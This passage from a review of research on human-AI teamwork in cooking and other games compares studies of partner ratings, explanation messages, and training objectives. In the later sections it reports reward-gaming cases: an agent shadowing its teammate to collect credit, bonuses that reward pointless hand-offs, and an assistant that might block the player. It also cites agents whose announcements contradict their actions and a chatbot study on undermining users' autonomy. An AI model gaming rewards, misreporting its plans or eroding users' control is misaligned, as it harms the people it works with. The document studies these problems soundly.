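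In the larger study, unlike in 2021, SmartBot and Other-Play received similar teamwork ratings, perhaps because fewer of the players were experts. Agents trained by Off-Belief Learning, which starts from what the cards and hints literally reveal instead of from private codes, received some of the highest ratings. People can therefore like a learned partner at least as much as one with handwritten rules.

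### Warmth and competence in a game of coins

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, studied perceived warmth and competence in Coins, a game in which partners can help or hurt each other. Two players of different colours walk around a small room and pick up coins in either colour. A player earns 1 point for any coin they take, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

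If ten coins of each colour appear and both players take only their own colour, they earn 10 points each. If each player instead takes five coins of each colour, they still collect ten coins each, but each loses 10 points because the other took five coins of their colour, so both end up with 0. In the cooking game, one player cannot gain points by making the other lose them.

The researchers trained agents to be either selfish or prosocial, meaning that they also valued the other player's reward. They then made a version of each that replaced half its actions with random ones. They expected the four agents to differ independently in warmth and competence. After each one-minute round, players rated the agent on five-point scales. The warmth score combined the ratings for "warm" and "well-intentioned", and the competence score combined those for "competent" and "intelligent".

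As intended, players found the prosocial agents much warmer than the selfish ones and the steady agents more competent than the erratic ones, although the difference in competence was smaller.

In the first two studies, each person played with all four agents and compared them in pairs. The second study added 2 points to every outcome so that nobody could lose points. In the third study, each person played one round with one agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. The table shows how well three kinds of information accounted for these decisions, measured by $R^2$, which runs from 0 to 1. The third study used a different version of $R^2$, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

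| Study | Players | Player's score | Which agents they met | Ratings of warmth and competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: compare two agents | 101 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 2: compare two agents, no losses | 99 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3: play again or alone | 301 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Ratings of competence and warmth were the best predictors in all three studies, and they still improved the predictions when the analysis also included the score. Warmth contributed most of this predictive power. In the third study, each extra point of warmth roughly doubled the odds that a player would choose the same partner again. For a player with a 50% chance of doing so, one extra point would raise the probability to about 68%.

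Warmth ratings may partly reflect how much players expect to earn with a partner. A partner that leaves your coins alone will probably do so again, and this behavior may predict the next round better than your last score does. Players were paid for their points, so someone who cared only about money could also prefer a warm partner.

Unexpectedly, players in the first two studies were less likely to prefer an agent they considered more competent, once the analysis accounted for warmth. In the third study, competence made no significant difference. *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026) suggests that players may have associated competence with selfishness. A selfish agent also does more harm when it is competent, and players did prefer the erratic selfish agent to the steady one. But if the score captures that harm, the harm cannot fully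 explain the effect, which remained after McKee and colleagues accounted for the score.

Players have less reason to dislike a competent partner in a cooking game, where a better cook earns points for both. They may still resent a partner that leaves them nothing to do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* reports slowing its agents down for this reason. The shared score also gives both cooks the same interest in earning points, so if players see some agents as warmer than others, they must be judging by something else, such as whether the agent steps aside or takes a soup they were about to collect.

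### Believing that the partner is human

Players may also judge the same behaviour differently if they think it comes from a person. Samson and Zaleskiewicz tested this with 400 people in the United States, who played one round of a trust game. Each had 10 tokens and could send any number to another player. The researchers tripled the tokens sent, and the other player decided how many to return.

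A short description introduced the other player as a human or an AI agent, as a partner who wanted the best for the participant or an opponent who wanted the best for themselves, and as having a skill of 1 or 10 out of 10. People sent an average of 5.6 tokens to humans and 4.9 to AI agents. The entire difference came from the selfish players:

| Described as | Tokens sent to a human | Tokens sent to an AI agent |
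|---|---|---|
| Wanting what's best for the participant | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Wanting what's best for themselves | 4.9 | 3.5 |

The evidence that the label matters more for selfish players is borderline ($p$ = 0.04), and people were responding to a description of the other player, whom they had never seen act. If the pattern is real, the label should matter less in cooking games, where both players visibly share a goal.

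Other experiments have produced conflicting results on the direction of the effect. Nature Asia reports that, in a repeated game where players could exploit each other, people cooperated less when they believed their partner was a bot. Telling some of them that they would do better to treat it like a human made no difference. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) describes this "machine penalty" as a consistent finding, but concludes from its own experiment that behaviour matters more than identity in mixed groups.

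When the partners share a goal, the penalty can disappear or reverse. *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate* had people solve chess puzzles and design trusses (frameworks of connected beams) with a teammate labelled as human or AI. People accepted decisions more often when the teammate was labelled as AI. The team's results depended on how good the teammate was, not on the label. However, people may expect a computer to be good at chess without expecting it to be good at cooking.

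The label can also affect who gets the blame. *Are artificial team mates scapegoats in computer games*, a qualitative study of 16 people playing a team game, found that players assigned credit and blame differently depending on whether they believed a teammate was human, and misjudged the teammate's skill as a result. In *Blame games*, which compared 250 people's reactions to errors, mistakes by humans provoked stronger negative emotions than mistakes by AI, whether the error was serious or minor.

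Leaving the partner unlabelled does not remove the problem, because players will guess whether it is human and often guess wrong. In one multiplayer video game, only 10 of 22 people with human co-players recognised them as human, according to *Behavioral Cues of Humanness in Complex Environments*. A study described by the University of Waterloo suggests that people can enjoy a game more when they believe their teammates are human, even if they are mistaken.

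### The unfinished test in the kitchen

In *Two Many Cooks*, Rosero, Dinh and colleagues (2021) planned to test whether labelling a partner as a human or an AI changes how competent it seems. About 102 experienced players would play Overcooked 2, the commercial sequel to the original game, with a partner introduced as one or the other. The partner would always be a member of the research team, so any difference in perceived competence would come from the player's belief.

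Players would give spoken instructions, and the partner could reply only with the game's emoticons. Each player would complete three easier and three harder levels and rate the team after each. The researchers would also measure the proportion of instructions the partner carried out. They predicted that pressure would harm communication and scores more when people thought they were working with an AI.

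The plan does not mention keeping the hidden partner from learning which label the player had seen. This is a weakness, because a partner who knew might play differently without meaning to.

This project does not seem to have published any results. The 2021 plan is its only entry among the selected publications on Andres Rosero's university page. There also does not seem to be a published study in which the same kitchen partner plays under both labels.

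Existing comparisons with human cooks cannot fill the gap. Eight of Sarkar and colleagues' players also cooked in person with an expert and called them "very good", but the expert differed from the agents in skill as well as in being human. McDonald and Gonzalez came closer in their study of Cramped Room, where people played with either a human or an agent and afterwards said which they thought it was. They have not reported the answers. Even those would show only whether players' opinions of a partner were correlated with their beliefs about whether it was human, since players might have decided that a partner was human because they liked it.

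## Partners that talk and explain themselves

Most of the agents described so far are silent. Players learn what an agent is doing from its movements or, in one study, from settings displayed on the screen. Language models have made it easier to build partners that send and respond to messages, and researchers have begun to test whether people work better with such partners or like them more.

### What a message can do, and what it costs

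In a timed kitchen, a partner can announce a plan ("I'll get the dish"), make a request ("We need bread") or give a reason ("That order is about to expire"). An announcement can keep both cooks from fetching a dish for the same soup, and a request can alert the other cook to something they missed. A reason may stay useful for longer, because a player who learns that the agent puts expiring orders first can predict what it will do with the next one.

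Each message also takes some of the player's attention. As an invented example, suppose that reading a message takes one second and an unnecessary trip for a dish takes six. If the message prevents such a trip with probability $p$, it saves $6p-1$ seconds on average, so it is worth reading only if $p$ is above one in six. The message doesn't help if the player wasn't going to make the trip. Spoken messages let players keep watching the kitchen, but they are harder to ignore than written ones.

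Delay is another drawback, because language models take time to answer. In a kitchen that runs at ten steps a second, a two-second delay is enough time to cook a soup. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, dealt with this by dividing the work. In their agent, HLA, a large model interprets the player's commands and writes replies, a smaller and faster model picks the next job, and a simple script moves the character. If a player says "Chop 3 tomatoes" and later "one more", the agent can keep working while the large model works out what "one more" refers to.

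Players scored about 50% higher with HLA than with the comparison agents and liked it best. Each comparison agent lacked one of HLA's parts, so the result supports dividing the work among those parts more than it supports talking.

### Explanations in text and speech

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested whether players benefit when an agent tells them what it is doing. ("XAI" means explainable AI.) The agent has a manager that chooses one of twelve jobs, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup, and a second part that carries out the job. A program can turn the manager's choice into a sentence. Most of these sentences are announcements, such as "I'll" followed by the job, and give no reason for the choice, though Fernandes and Sardinha call them explanations.

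In a pilot with eight graduate students, the agent sent a message at every time step. The students could not keep up, and many messages reflected brief changes of plan that did not affect them. In the final version, the agent sent a message only if the player was in its way, or if the agent was starting a job essential to a soup, had walked a long way since its last message, or had switched jobs. Messages were at least six seconds apart.

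The 38 players, most of them experienced with video games, each played four 80-second rounds in Counter Circuit. Fernandes and Sardinha randomly assigned them to receive no explanations, explanations as text at the bottom of the screen, or the same explanations in a synthetic voice. Players rated their workload after every round, and at the end they rated their impressions of the agent and the team's fluency.

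| | No explanations | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Average improvement per round, in points | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Bond with the agent (1–7) | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| How human the agent seemed (1–5) | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.4 |

#### Scores

Players without explanations averaged 11 points more than the combined average of the other two groups, or about half a soup. This difference was not significant (*p* = 0.14), but the study could easily have missed a real one. The researchers estimated that it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.86 standard deviations, or about 18 points, nearly a whole soup. Given the margin of error, explanations could have lowered scores by up to 25 points a round or raised them by up to about 4.

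Players who received explanations improved faster, though the difference was again not significant (*p* = 0.09). Players without explanations scored higher overall, so they may have had less left to learn.

#### Ratings

Of the 13 scales for fluency and impressions of the agent, only the one for players' bond with it showed a clear difference. Players who heard the explanations rated this bond 1.4 points lower than those who received none, and 1.0 point lower than those who read them. The result remained significant after correction for the 13 tests. Ratings from players who read the explanations did not differ significantly from those of players who received none, but with 14 players in each group, text could still have lowered the bond by as much as 1.2 points. Fernandes and Sardinha found no significant differences in workload.

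They suggest that a spoken announcement sounds like a promise, which this agent cannot keep because its manager chooses a job again at every step. Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent has a 2% chance of abandoning its current job at each step. At ten steps a second, the chance that it still has the announced job is $0.98^{20}\approx 0.67$ after two seconds and $0.98^{40}\approx 0.45$ after four. Text messages stayed on the screen for four seconds, so in this example more than half would be wrong by the time they disappeared.

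One player in the text group noticed that, in the last two rounds, the agent repeatedly announced one job and then did another. Others in that group missed the messages until the later rounds, which may be why text did less harm. The study therefore provides little evidence about how text affects people who read it.

The voice itself could also have weakened players' bond with the agent. Each player's web browser produced the voice, so its quality varied, and players may have disliked the interruptions whatever it said. Researchers could test this by giving the same voice to an agent that sticks to each job it announces. If players bonded with that agent as strongly as with a silent one, the likely cause would be the original agent's failure to stick to its announced jobs.

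Earlier research had been more encouraging. According to Fernandes and Sardinha, players in a 2021 Minecraft study gave higher ratings to agents that explained themselves, whether or not the explanations improved performance. Beginners did better with simple status messages, while experts did worse with explanations. The Minecraft agent followed a handwritten policy, so its words may have matched its actions more closely.

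### How often a partner should speak

Liu, Shrutika and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared four versions of an agent driven by GPT-4o, a language model that is now dated:

| Version | When it spoke |
|---|---|
| Inactive | Never |
| Passive | Only in response to the player |
| Active | In response to the player, and about every 20 seconds to suggest a strategy |
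| Superactive | Continually, with instructions for every job |

Sixteen people played a 60-second round with each version in an easy, a medium and a hard kitchen. The medium and hard kitchens had more dead ends, and the hard one also had orders that needed both onions and tomatoes. A correct soup earned 53 points, and a faulty one earned part of that.

The best amount of talking depended on the kitchen. In the easy one, teams did best with the passive agent, averaging 83.6 points, compared with 53.6 across all four versions. The superactive agent overtook the passive one in the medium kitchen. In the hard kitchen, both of the more talkative agents beat the other two, but the active agent did better than the superactive one. Some players found the agent's advice there inadequate, and one complained of having to give it long instructions. (The paper also says that scores with the passive agent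 fell from almost 40 points in the easy kitchen to about 10 in the hard one. That contradicts the 83.6 and probably refers to the inactive agent.)

Players rated the agent as more intelligent with each step from inactive to superactive, and their trust followed a similar trend. They also disagreed more about the talkative versions.

Players didn't necessarily want to play with the agent they considered most intelligent. In the easy kitchen, more than half preferred the inactive agent, although it had the lowest score. In what seems to be the medium kitchen, nine of the 16 preferred the passive agent and none chose the superactive one, although teams scored almost twice as much with the superactive agent. Extra help made little difference to satisfaction in the easy kitchen, but players were more satisfied with the active versions in harder kitchens.

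Liu and colleagues explain this with flow theory, which holds that people are most engaged when a task matches their skill. On this view, players welcome help only when the kitchen is too hard for them, and otherwise find it a nuisance. As evidence, they report a correlation of 0.93 between engagement and satisfaction. However, its *p*-value (0.00275) is about what seven data points would give, so they seem to have correlated the averages for the seven levels of engagement. Averaging hides most of the variation between players. Players may also have felt more engaged and more satisfied because a round went well.

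The study probably understates the drawbacks of talking, because the game paused while the player and agent discussed strategy. If the game had kept running, the same conversation might not have been worth the cooking time it took up.

### Feeling understood

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined whether an agent that tries to understand its partner makes the partner feel understood. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or intends. The agent used GPT-4o mini, also now dated, and had a module that regularly wrote a short summary of the player's habits, such as tending to start with the most urgent order. The researchers could switch this module off.

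Players made burgers with the agent in a kitchen based on Counter Circuit. In some groups players could send messages by clicking buttons, and in some the agent could send messages of up to ten words. Each person played three games with the module on and three with it off, without knowing which was which. The study recruited 80 people and analysed data from 68, with 16 to 18 in each group.

The table gives the average of players' best scores and their agreement, on a five-point scale, that the agent understood them.

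| Who could send messages | Best score, module off | Best score, module on | Felt understood, module off | Felt understood, module on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 | 3.75 | 3.94 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 | 3.47 | 3.59 |
| Only the player | 175.6 | 168.5 | 4.00 | 3.59 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 | 3.44 | 3.83 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the module had no significant effect on the score but made players in every group feel better understood (*p* < 0.001). Their own table of averages does not support this split between feeling understood and team score. When only the player could send messages, people felt less understood with the module on. Averaged over all 68 players, the module raised the rating by less than 0.1 points. The score and the rating also rose together in three groups and fell together in the fourth.

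Teams in which both partners could send messages scored lowest, but their players felt the most understood on average. The differences in ratings are small for groups of this size, so this pattern may be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues report that communication had a significant effect on the score, and silent teams scored highest. Players who could send messages said doing so added to their workload, but most sent fewer than one per game, so the time spent clicking can't explain much of the difference. The agent's messages may have been more distracting, although most players who received them said they found it hard to pay attention to them. The agent also took messages into account when planning, so it may have behaved differently.

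Players mostly judged by the agent's actions whether it understood them, for instance by whether it took on a different job from theirs. Some said that reading its messages helped them avoid duplicating work. Others noticed that its messages did not match its actions.

### Language-model partners that work in silence

Two studies from 2025 tested language-model partners that sent no messages and so could affect players only through their actions. In *DPMT*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2025) built an agent that estimates what the player knows about the game, how they like to work and what they intend to do next. Thirty people played with it and three other agents in three kitchens. The new agent had the highest average score in each kitchen, and players gave it average ratings of 4.0 to 4.1 out of 5 for ability, fluency and understanding. They rated HLA, which they gave no commands, 2.8 to 3.2.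 A version of the new agent that made no estimates about the player was rated 2.0 to 2.2, but in earlier tests it had also blocked the way and let food burn, so its low ratings may simply reflect poor cooking.

The other study, *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also tested an agent with and without a theory-of-mind module. Its agent follows simple rules from moment to moment while a language model revises those rules in the background. This design greatly improved slow models' scores. With scripted partners, one reasoning model scored 55 in this design but −43 in a more conventional one, because the agent contributed nothing and missed orders reduced the score.

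When 68 people played with the agent, they scored higher with the module than without it in both kitchens. In the first kitchen, players also ranked the version with the module higher. In the second, they scored 161 points with the module and 152 without it, but they slightly preferred the version without the module and ranked that version higher for cooperation.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that players liked the version without the module because it did more of the work, but it did only slightly more, 62% compared with 59% for the other version. The preference was also tiny. The two versions received 95 and 89 points from 32 players, with four points for a first place and one for a last, a difference of less than a fifth of a place per player. The difference in game scores was about as large as the uncertainty in each average, so this is weak evidence that score and preference diverged.

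### Separating words from actions

The explanation study by Fernandes and Sardinha best separates the effects of words from those of actions, because the agent used the same policy in all three groups. Their result for the bond must therefore come from the spoken messages or from how players reacted to them. But players may have disliked the messages because the agent's actions didn't match them, in which case the messages did harm only in combination with those actions.

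There is also some evidence that an agent's messages can improve people's opinion of it. *CollabBench* (2026) tested this with 15 people, who worked with three versions of a small language model in a slower household task. Two versions had received extra training. The first was rewarded only for completing the task, while the second was also rewarded for communicating and behaving considerately. Both needed significantly fewer steps than the version without extra training. People rated the second much higher for helpfulness, trust and empathy, and described the first as efficient but cold. However, the additional rewards covered actions as well as messages, so the messages may not fully explain the higher ratings.

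The other two studies of messages cannot separate the effect of the agent's words from the effect of its actions, because players could change what the agent did by talking to it. In the study of how often to speak, for example, a player could tell the agent to leave onions on a particular counter. Players may have trusted the talkative versions more because of what the agent said, or because they could influence what it did.

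There is stronger evidence that a partner's actions matter than that its words help in a fast-paced cooking game. Players rated some silent agents much higher than others and often ignored messages when they had them. One study linked words to higher trust and perceived intelligence, but another linked them to a weaker bond. Neither shows that people would choose a talking partner over an equally good silent one.

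A direct test would use one agent that writes messages in every game but shows them to only half of the players, none of whom could reply. The agent would plan the same way for both groups, and players would say whether they wanted to play with it again. Repeating the test with an agent that always finishes the job it announces would show whether people dislike the messages themselves or only those that turn out to be false.

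## Whether maximising team reward produces partners people want

Almost every agent in these studies, including the ones players liked best, learned by maximising team reward. If that is enough to produce partners people want, researchers can keep improving the score and expect players to like the agents more. Otherwise, they have to decide what else to reward.

### The case for team reward

The argument that team reward is enough has three premises:

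1. Players want to score.
2. An agent can score well with many different people only if it accommodates them.
3. An agent that maximises team reward with varied partners in training will score well with many different people.

If all three hold, this kind of training should produce partners that people want.

There is good evidence that practice with varied partners raises an agent's score with new people, and it often makes the agent more popular too. Players preferred FCP to its rivals, ranked PIP first most often in the study by Yang and colleagues, and found the agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* more fluent and trustworthy than one of its rivals. But nearly all the rivals had also learned by maximising team reward, so these studies cannot show whether people would prefer an agent with a different objective.

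Players want to score, but they also want other things. In Hanabi, Siu and colleagues found that the score only weakly predicted how players rated an agent's teamwork. Gao, Liu and colleagues asked 30 experienced players of *Honor of Kings*, a battle game with teams of five, what they wanted from a match (*Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, 2024). A high personal performance score got the most votes, ahead of winning. The cooking game has no personal score, so its players may care more about the team's result.

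The premise about accommodation is the weakest, because the word can mean two things. An agent may cope with whatever the player does, or it may help the player do what they are trying to do. A high score requires only the ability to cope. When Biswas and colleagues paired agents with models of human play in Counter Circuit, the results were:

| Agent | Score | Constructive interdependencies |
|---|---|---|
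| HSP | 160 | 4.5 |
| MEP | 140 | 1.1 |
| COLE | 100 | 7.5 |
| FCP | 100 | 6.0 |

The two highest-scoring agents made the least use of what their partners did for them, or did the least for their partners. Four agents are too few to establish a trend, and MEP's interdependence figure may be a copying error, because it is identical to the one the paper gives for MEP playing with itself. Even without MEP, nothing in the table suggests that an agent has to cooperate closely to score well.

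### What the objective leaves out

Many policies earn nearly the same team reward, and players may like some of them much more than others. Suppose agent A and its partner average 7.0 deliveries a round with one useful hand-off, while agent B and its partner average 6.8 deliveries with four. A designer maximising team reward would choose A, even if players preferred B.

No player would notice a difference of 0.2 deliveries a round. If the number of deliveries typically varies by about one from round to round, a researcher would need around 400 rounds with each agent to detect that difference reliably. At ten cents a soup, it is worth two cents a round. Players might easily notice the hand-offs, but these affect the training reward only through the soups they help to make.

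Team reward can also favour an agent that works alone, because partners seldom respond to offers of help early in training. The problem may get worse as agents become more skilled. An agent that can fetch an onion in half the time a player takes will usually increase the team reward by fetching it, even if the player was already on the way.

Finally, simulated partners never get annoyed or quit, however often an agent blocks them, but people can. Suppose a player has a 20% chance of quitting after each round with agent A and a 15% chance with agent B. They will play an average of 5 rounds with A and 6.7 with B, delivering 35 soups with A and about 45 with B. Agent B is then better even by total soups delivered, because players' feelings affect how many rounds they play. Researchers could add quitting to their simulations, but they would need data on when people quit. Most of these studies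 provide little such data because they ask players to complete a fixed number of rounds.

### How much better training could fix

The conflict between score and preference may result mostly from poor training. Collisions and long waits annoy players and also reduce the number of soups a team delivers, so an agent that gets better at scoring should cause fewer of both. CEC got better ratings than E3T despite a lower score, but CECP, the later agent from Zhang and colleagues, had both the highest score and the least frustrated players in its study.

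Better practice partners would also break some of the ties. An agent that ignores onions on the counter loses no reward if its practice partners never leave any there, but it would lose a lot with partners that did little else. Biswas and colleagues' scripted cook was a partner of this kind, and the agents were unprepared for it. Teams with COLE managed 0.6 constructive interdependencies a round, compared with 4.4 if COLE had followed the cook's plan. For MEP the figures were 0.8 and 6.6. HSP and FCP delivered nothing, so they could have raised their scores by cooperating, and they would have learned to do so if trained for team reward with the right partners.

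But better training on team reward cannot teach an agent what people prefer when the choice barely affects the score. In the target-catching game, most players rejected the Ignorant agent even though its teams scored well. In the cooking game, McDonald and Gonzalez found that people took over more deliveries with no observable change in the team's performance. If they did so because they enjoyed serving soup, an agent that perfectly maximised team reward would still deliver the soup itself whenever it was a step closer to the pot.

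The reply therefore holds for behaviour that wastes time, but not for behaviour that only changes who does what. Nobody seems to have measured how much players care about who does what once an agent rarely wastes time.

### A bonus for hand-offs

Training could instead reward cooperation directly. In the example of agents A and B, a bonus of 0.3 for each useful hand-off raises A's total to 7.0 + 0.3 = 7.3 and B's to 6.8 + 1.2 = 8.0, so training would now favour B.

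Biswas and colleagues tried this with FCP, MEP and HSP. They changed the training reward to

$$r_{\text{modified}}=r_{\text{task}}+0.3\,r_{\text{teaming}}$$

where $r_{\text{teaming}}$ measures constructive interdependence. Over 5 million steps of training, all three methods produced steadily more interdependence with the bonus and almost no increase without it. Task performance was about the same either way. This fits the idea that many policies earn similar scores, since the agents could change how they worked without giving up soups.

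The experiment was preliminary and ran for only 5 million training steps. The agents in *Controllable Complementarity* trained for 500 million, so a difference in score might have appeared with longer training. The study's 36 participants played only with the original agents, so it is unknown whether people would prefer an agent trained with the bonus.

The effect of a weight of 0.3 also depends on how many points the game gives per delivery, which is 1 in the example. At the standard 20 points, A would earn 140.3 and B 137.2, so training would still favour A. The bonus would have to exceed 1.3 points per hand-off for training to favour B.

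A bonus that is too large can also reward unnecessary hand-offs. Suppose agent C passes all three onions and the dish across a counter for every soup, even when it is standing next to the pot. This slows the team to 4 deliveries but produces 16 hand-offs. At 1 point per delivery and 0.3 per hand-off, C earns 8.8, more than either A or B. All 16 hand-offs could still count as constructive.

In this example, only a bonus between about 0.07 and 0.23 selects B, and a researcher would not know that range in advance. Rewarding only hand-offs that save time would be safer, for example by comparing each one with the quickest way for a single cook to do the same job. Even then, a researcher who used the bonus would be assuming that players want to exchange onions, and some prefer to work alone.

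### Keeping the player's options open

Another approach rewards the agent for increasing the player's influence over what happens next, which researchers call empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) applies it to the cooking game. If $a^H_t$ is the player's action at step $t$, $s_t$ is the current state and $s^+$ is a state some time later, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t I(a^H_t;s^+\mid s_t)\right]$$

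$I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the player's action reduces uncertainty about the later state. The factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so the distant future counts for less. Suppose a player is equally likely to step left or right. If the agent blocks the corridor so that neither step has any effect, knowing the action doesn't help predict what follows, and $I$ is 0. If the way is clear and the two steps lead to different places, $I$ is 1 bit.

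To estimate this, the method learns two predictions of the future, one that uses the player's current action and one that does not. The agent's reward is based on the difference between them. The method doesn't require the score or any information about what the player wants.

With a model of human play as its partner, the agent did better than a helper that acted at random:

| Layout | Empowering agent | Random helper |
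|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 69.3 |

A random helper is a weak baseline, and the paper does not compare the method with an agent trained on team reward. It also does not test its own agent with people.

The paper gives an example of this kind of help from a game in Coordination Ring. The agent waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. A player might appreciate a partner that follows their lead, but filling the other pot would probably have started a soup sooner.

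In theory, empowerment should help people get what they want. The paper proves that increasing empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum for the person's average reward if the planning horizon is long enough, every state is reachable, and the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The last condition does not fit a kitchen, where nearly everyone wants soup at the serving window.

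Because of that mismatch, an agent could defer to the player in ways that let the team fail. When a soup is ready, the player's decision to fetch a dish changes little if the agent will serve the soup anyway, but it determines whether the team scores if the agent refuses to touch it. An empowering agent might therefore earn more reward by leaving the soup alone, even when the player is busy and time is running out. The paper acknowledges the general problem that people sometimes pursue goals that reduce their options, such as having a child, which leaves a family with fewer places to go on vacation.

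People have judged a related method in programming rather than in a game. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant trained to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. A language model estimates the probability of each possible continuation, and the assistant learns from the longest one that stays above a threshold. If the next three pieces of text have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the combined probability falls from 0.9 to 0.81 to 0.24, so with a threshold of 0.5 the suggestion ends after the second piece.

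Fourteen of 18 programmers (78%) preferred this assistant to the alternative, but with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from just over half to more than 90%. The programmers also accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted less of what they had accepted. It made 38% fewer suggestions, so they may simply have liked being interrupted less. The result may not carry over to cooking games, because a player can't ignore an agent standing in the corridor the way a programmer can ignore a suggestion.

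### Rewarding what the player achieves

Gao and colleagues come closest to directly testing whether a different objective makes a better partner. They started with Wukong, an agent trained to win *Honor of Kings*, and trained it further to help its human teammate reach the four personal goals that scored highest in their survey: a high performance score, more highlights, more participation and more resources.

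Their simplest version added the player's success on these goals to the reward for winning. The agent learned to follow its teammate around for the whole game. This earned it credit for the player's achievements, but it stopped doing its own job and its team lost far more often.

To fix this, Gao and colleagues developed Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain (RLHG), which estimates how well the player would have done with the original agent and rewards only improvements on that estimate. If a player would have scored 8 with the original agent, an agent that tags along while they score 8 gets no credit, but one that protects them while they score 10 gets credit for 2.

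The 30 players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%, then played 20 matches each without knowing which agents they had.

| | Top 1%, Wukong | Top 1%, RLHG | Top 30%, Wukong | Top 30%, RLHG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Player's performance score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |

Players rated RLHG higher than Wukong for the gaming experience and as a teammate overall, although they won less often with it. One player wrote that RLHG "frequently helps me do what I want to do". In one match, RLHG left a valuable monster for the player to defeat, whereas Wukong competed for it.

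This is good evidence that an agent can become more popular without winning more, but weaker evidence that players accept a worse result in exchange. If they split their matches evenly between the agents, wins fell by about 5 percentage points overall, with a margin of error of about 8. RLHG also spent half of its extra training with a simulated human teammate, while Wukong had trained only with other agents. Some of RLHG's popularity could come from that practice rather than the new objective. Testing a version of Wukong that had the same practice but trained only to win would separate the two effects.

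A similar objective in the cooking game might reward the agent for each soup the player serves. The agent could then hold back finished soups until the player was free, or do so little that the player had to serve everything. Comparing the player's deliveries with a baseline would not prevent this, because the player would still be serving more than the baseline.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) keeps a shared reward but makes it depend on what the player wants. In its version of Minecraft, a player and an assistant build a house from a plan that only the player has seen. Both gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each wrong block, so the assistant has to work out the plan from what the player does. Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert.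 Players also needed significantly fewer building actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone.

The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to stop the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself. The shared reward removes that incentive because a correct block earns the same reward whoever places it, but it also gives the assistant no reason to leave the last block to a player who wants to lay it. In a kitchen, the hidden part of the goal would have to include wishes such as "I want to serve the soups", and researchers would first have to find out which wishes players have.

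### Training on players' opinions

The most direct solution would be to train an agent on players' ratings or choices, but no published cooking agent seems to have been trained on its own partners' opinions.

*M3HF* (2025) uses people's feedback to train teams of agents in a version of Overcooked. These agents did better at making a salad than agents trained with hand-designed bonuses, such as one for chopping an ingredient. But the people watched recordings and pointed out failures of coordination rather than playing with the agents. The comparison also measures task performance, so it does not show whether anyone would enjoy cooking with these agents.

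Bhambri and colleagues describe how an agent could learn from its own partner. It would show the player pairs of recordings, ask which they preferred, and fit a reward to the answers with the Bradley–Terry model. But the player would have to keep playing while the agent learns, and CEC trained for 3 billion steps, or about 19 years at five steps a second. The agent could train on predicted moves instead, but in simulations of driving and robot movement, agents learned much less well when they had little access to the partner's real behaviour. Real people did not judge the trained agents.

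Language-model developers often ask people to compare single responses, but Laidlaw and colleagues also point out that this is hard to do with their building assistant. More than half of its actions were just movement, and a player can't easily say whether a step left was better than a step up.

A less demanding option is to reward behaviour that goes with good ratings. Siu and colleagues recommend combining the score with measures such as how varied an agent's actions are and how rarely it makes moves that look irrational. They have not trained such an agent, and they doubt that one formula would suit every task, since people may want a varied partner in Hanabi and a repetitive one on an assembly line. An agent could also exploit the formula, since in their own data the agent with the most varied actions, RandomBot, was the one players liked least.

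Real ratings can mislead too, particularly if people give them immediately. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it might weaken users' control over their own beliefs or decisions. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to do so. The paper suggests that training on short-term preferences may be a mistake, but also that people may really want to defer. In a cooking game, players might rate an agent that does everything well after one easy minute and badly after an hour. Asking them again after several sessions would help show whether they really want such a partner.

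### Whose preference counts

Any objective based on preference also has to account for disagreement among players. Suppose 60 of 100 players rate agent D 4 out of 5 and agent E 3, while the other 40 rate D 1 and E 5. D wins a vote by 60 to 40, but E has the higher average rating, 3.8 against 2.8. With the same players, training on choices could therefore produce D, while training on ratings could produce E. More data would not settle which is right, because that depends on whether a strong dislike should count for more than a mild preference.

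One way around this is to tailor the agent to each player, either by giving players settings, as Behavior Shaping does, or by having the agent learn what they like. That works with one player, but two people in the same kitchen have to share the agent. If one wants the agent to load onions and the other wants to load them himself or herself, it cannot please both.

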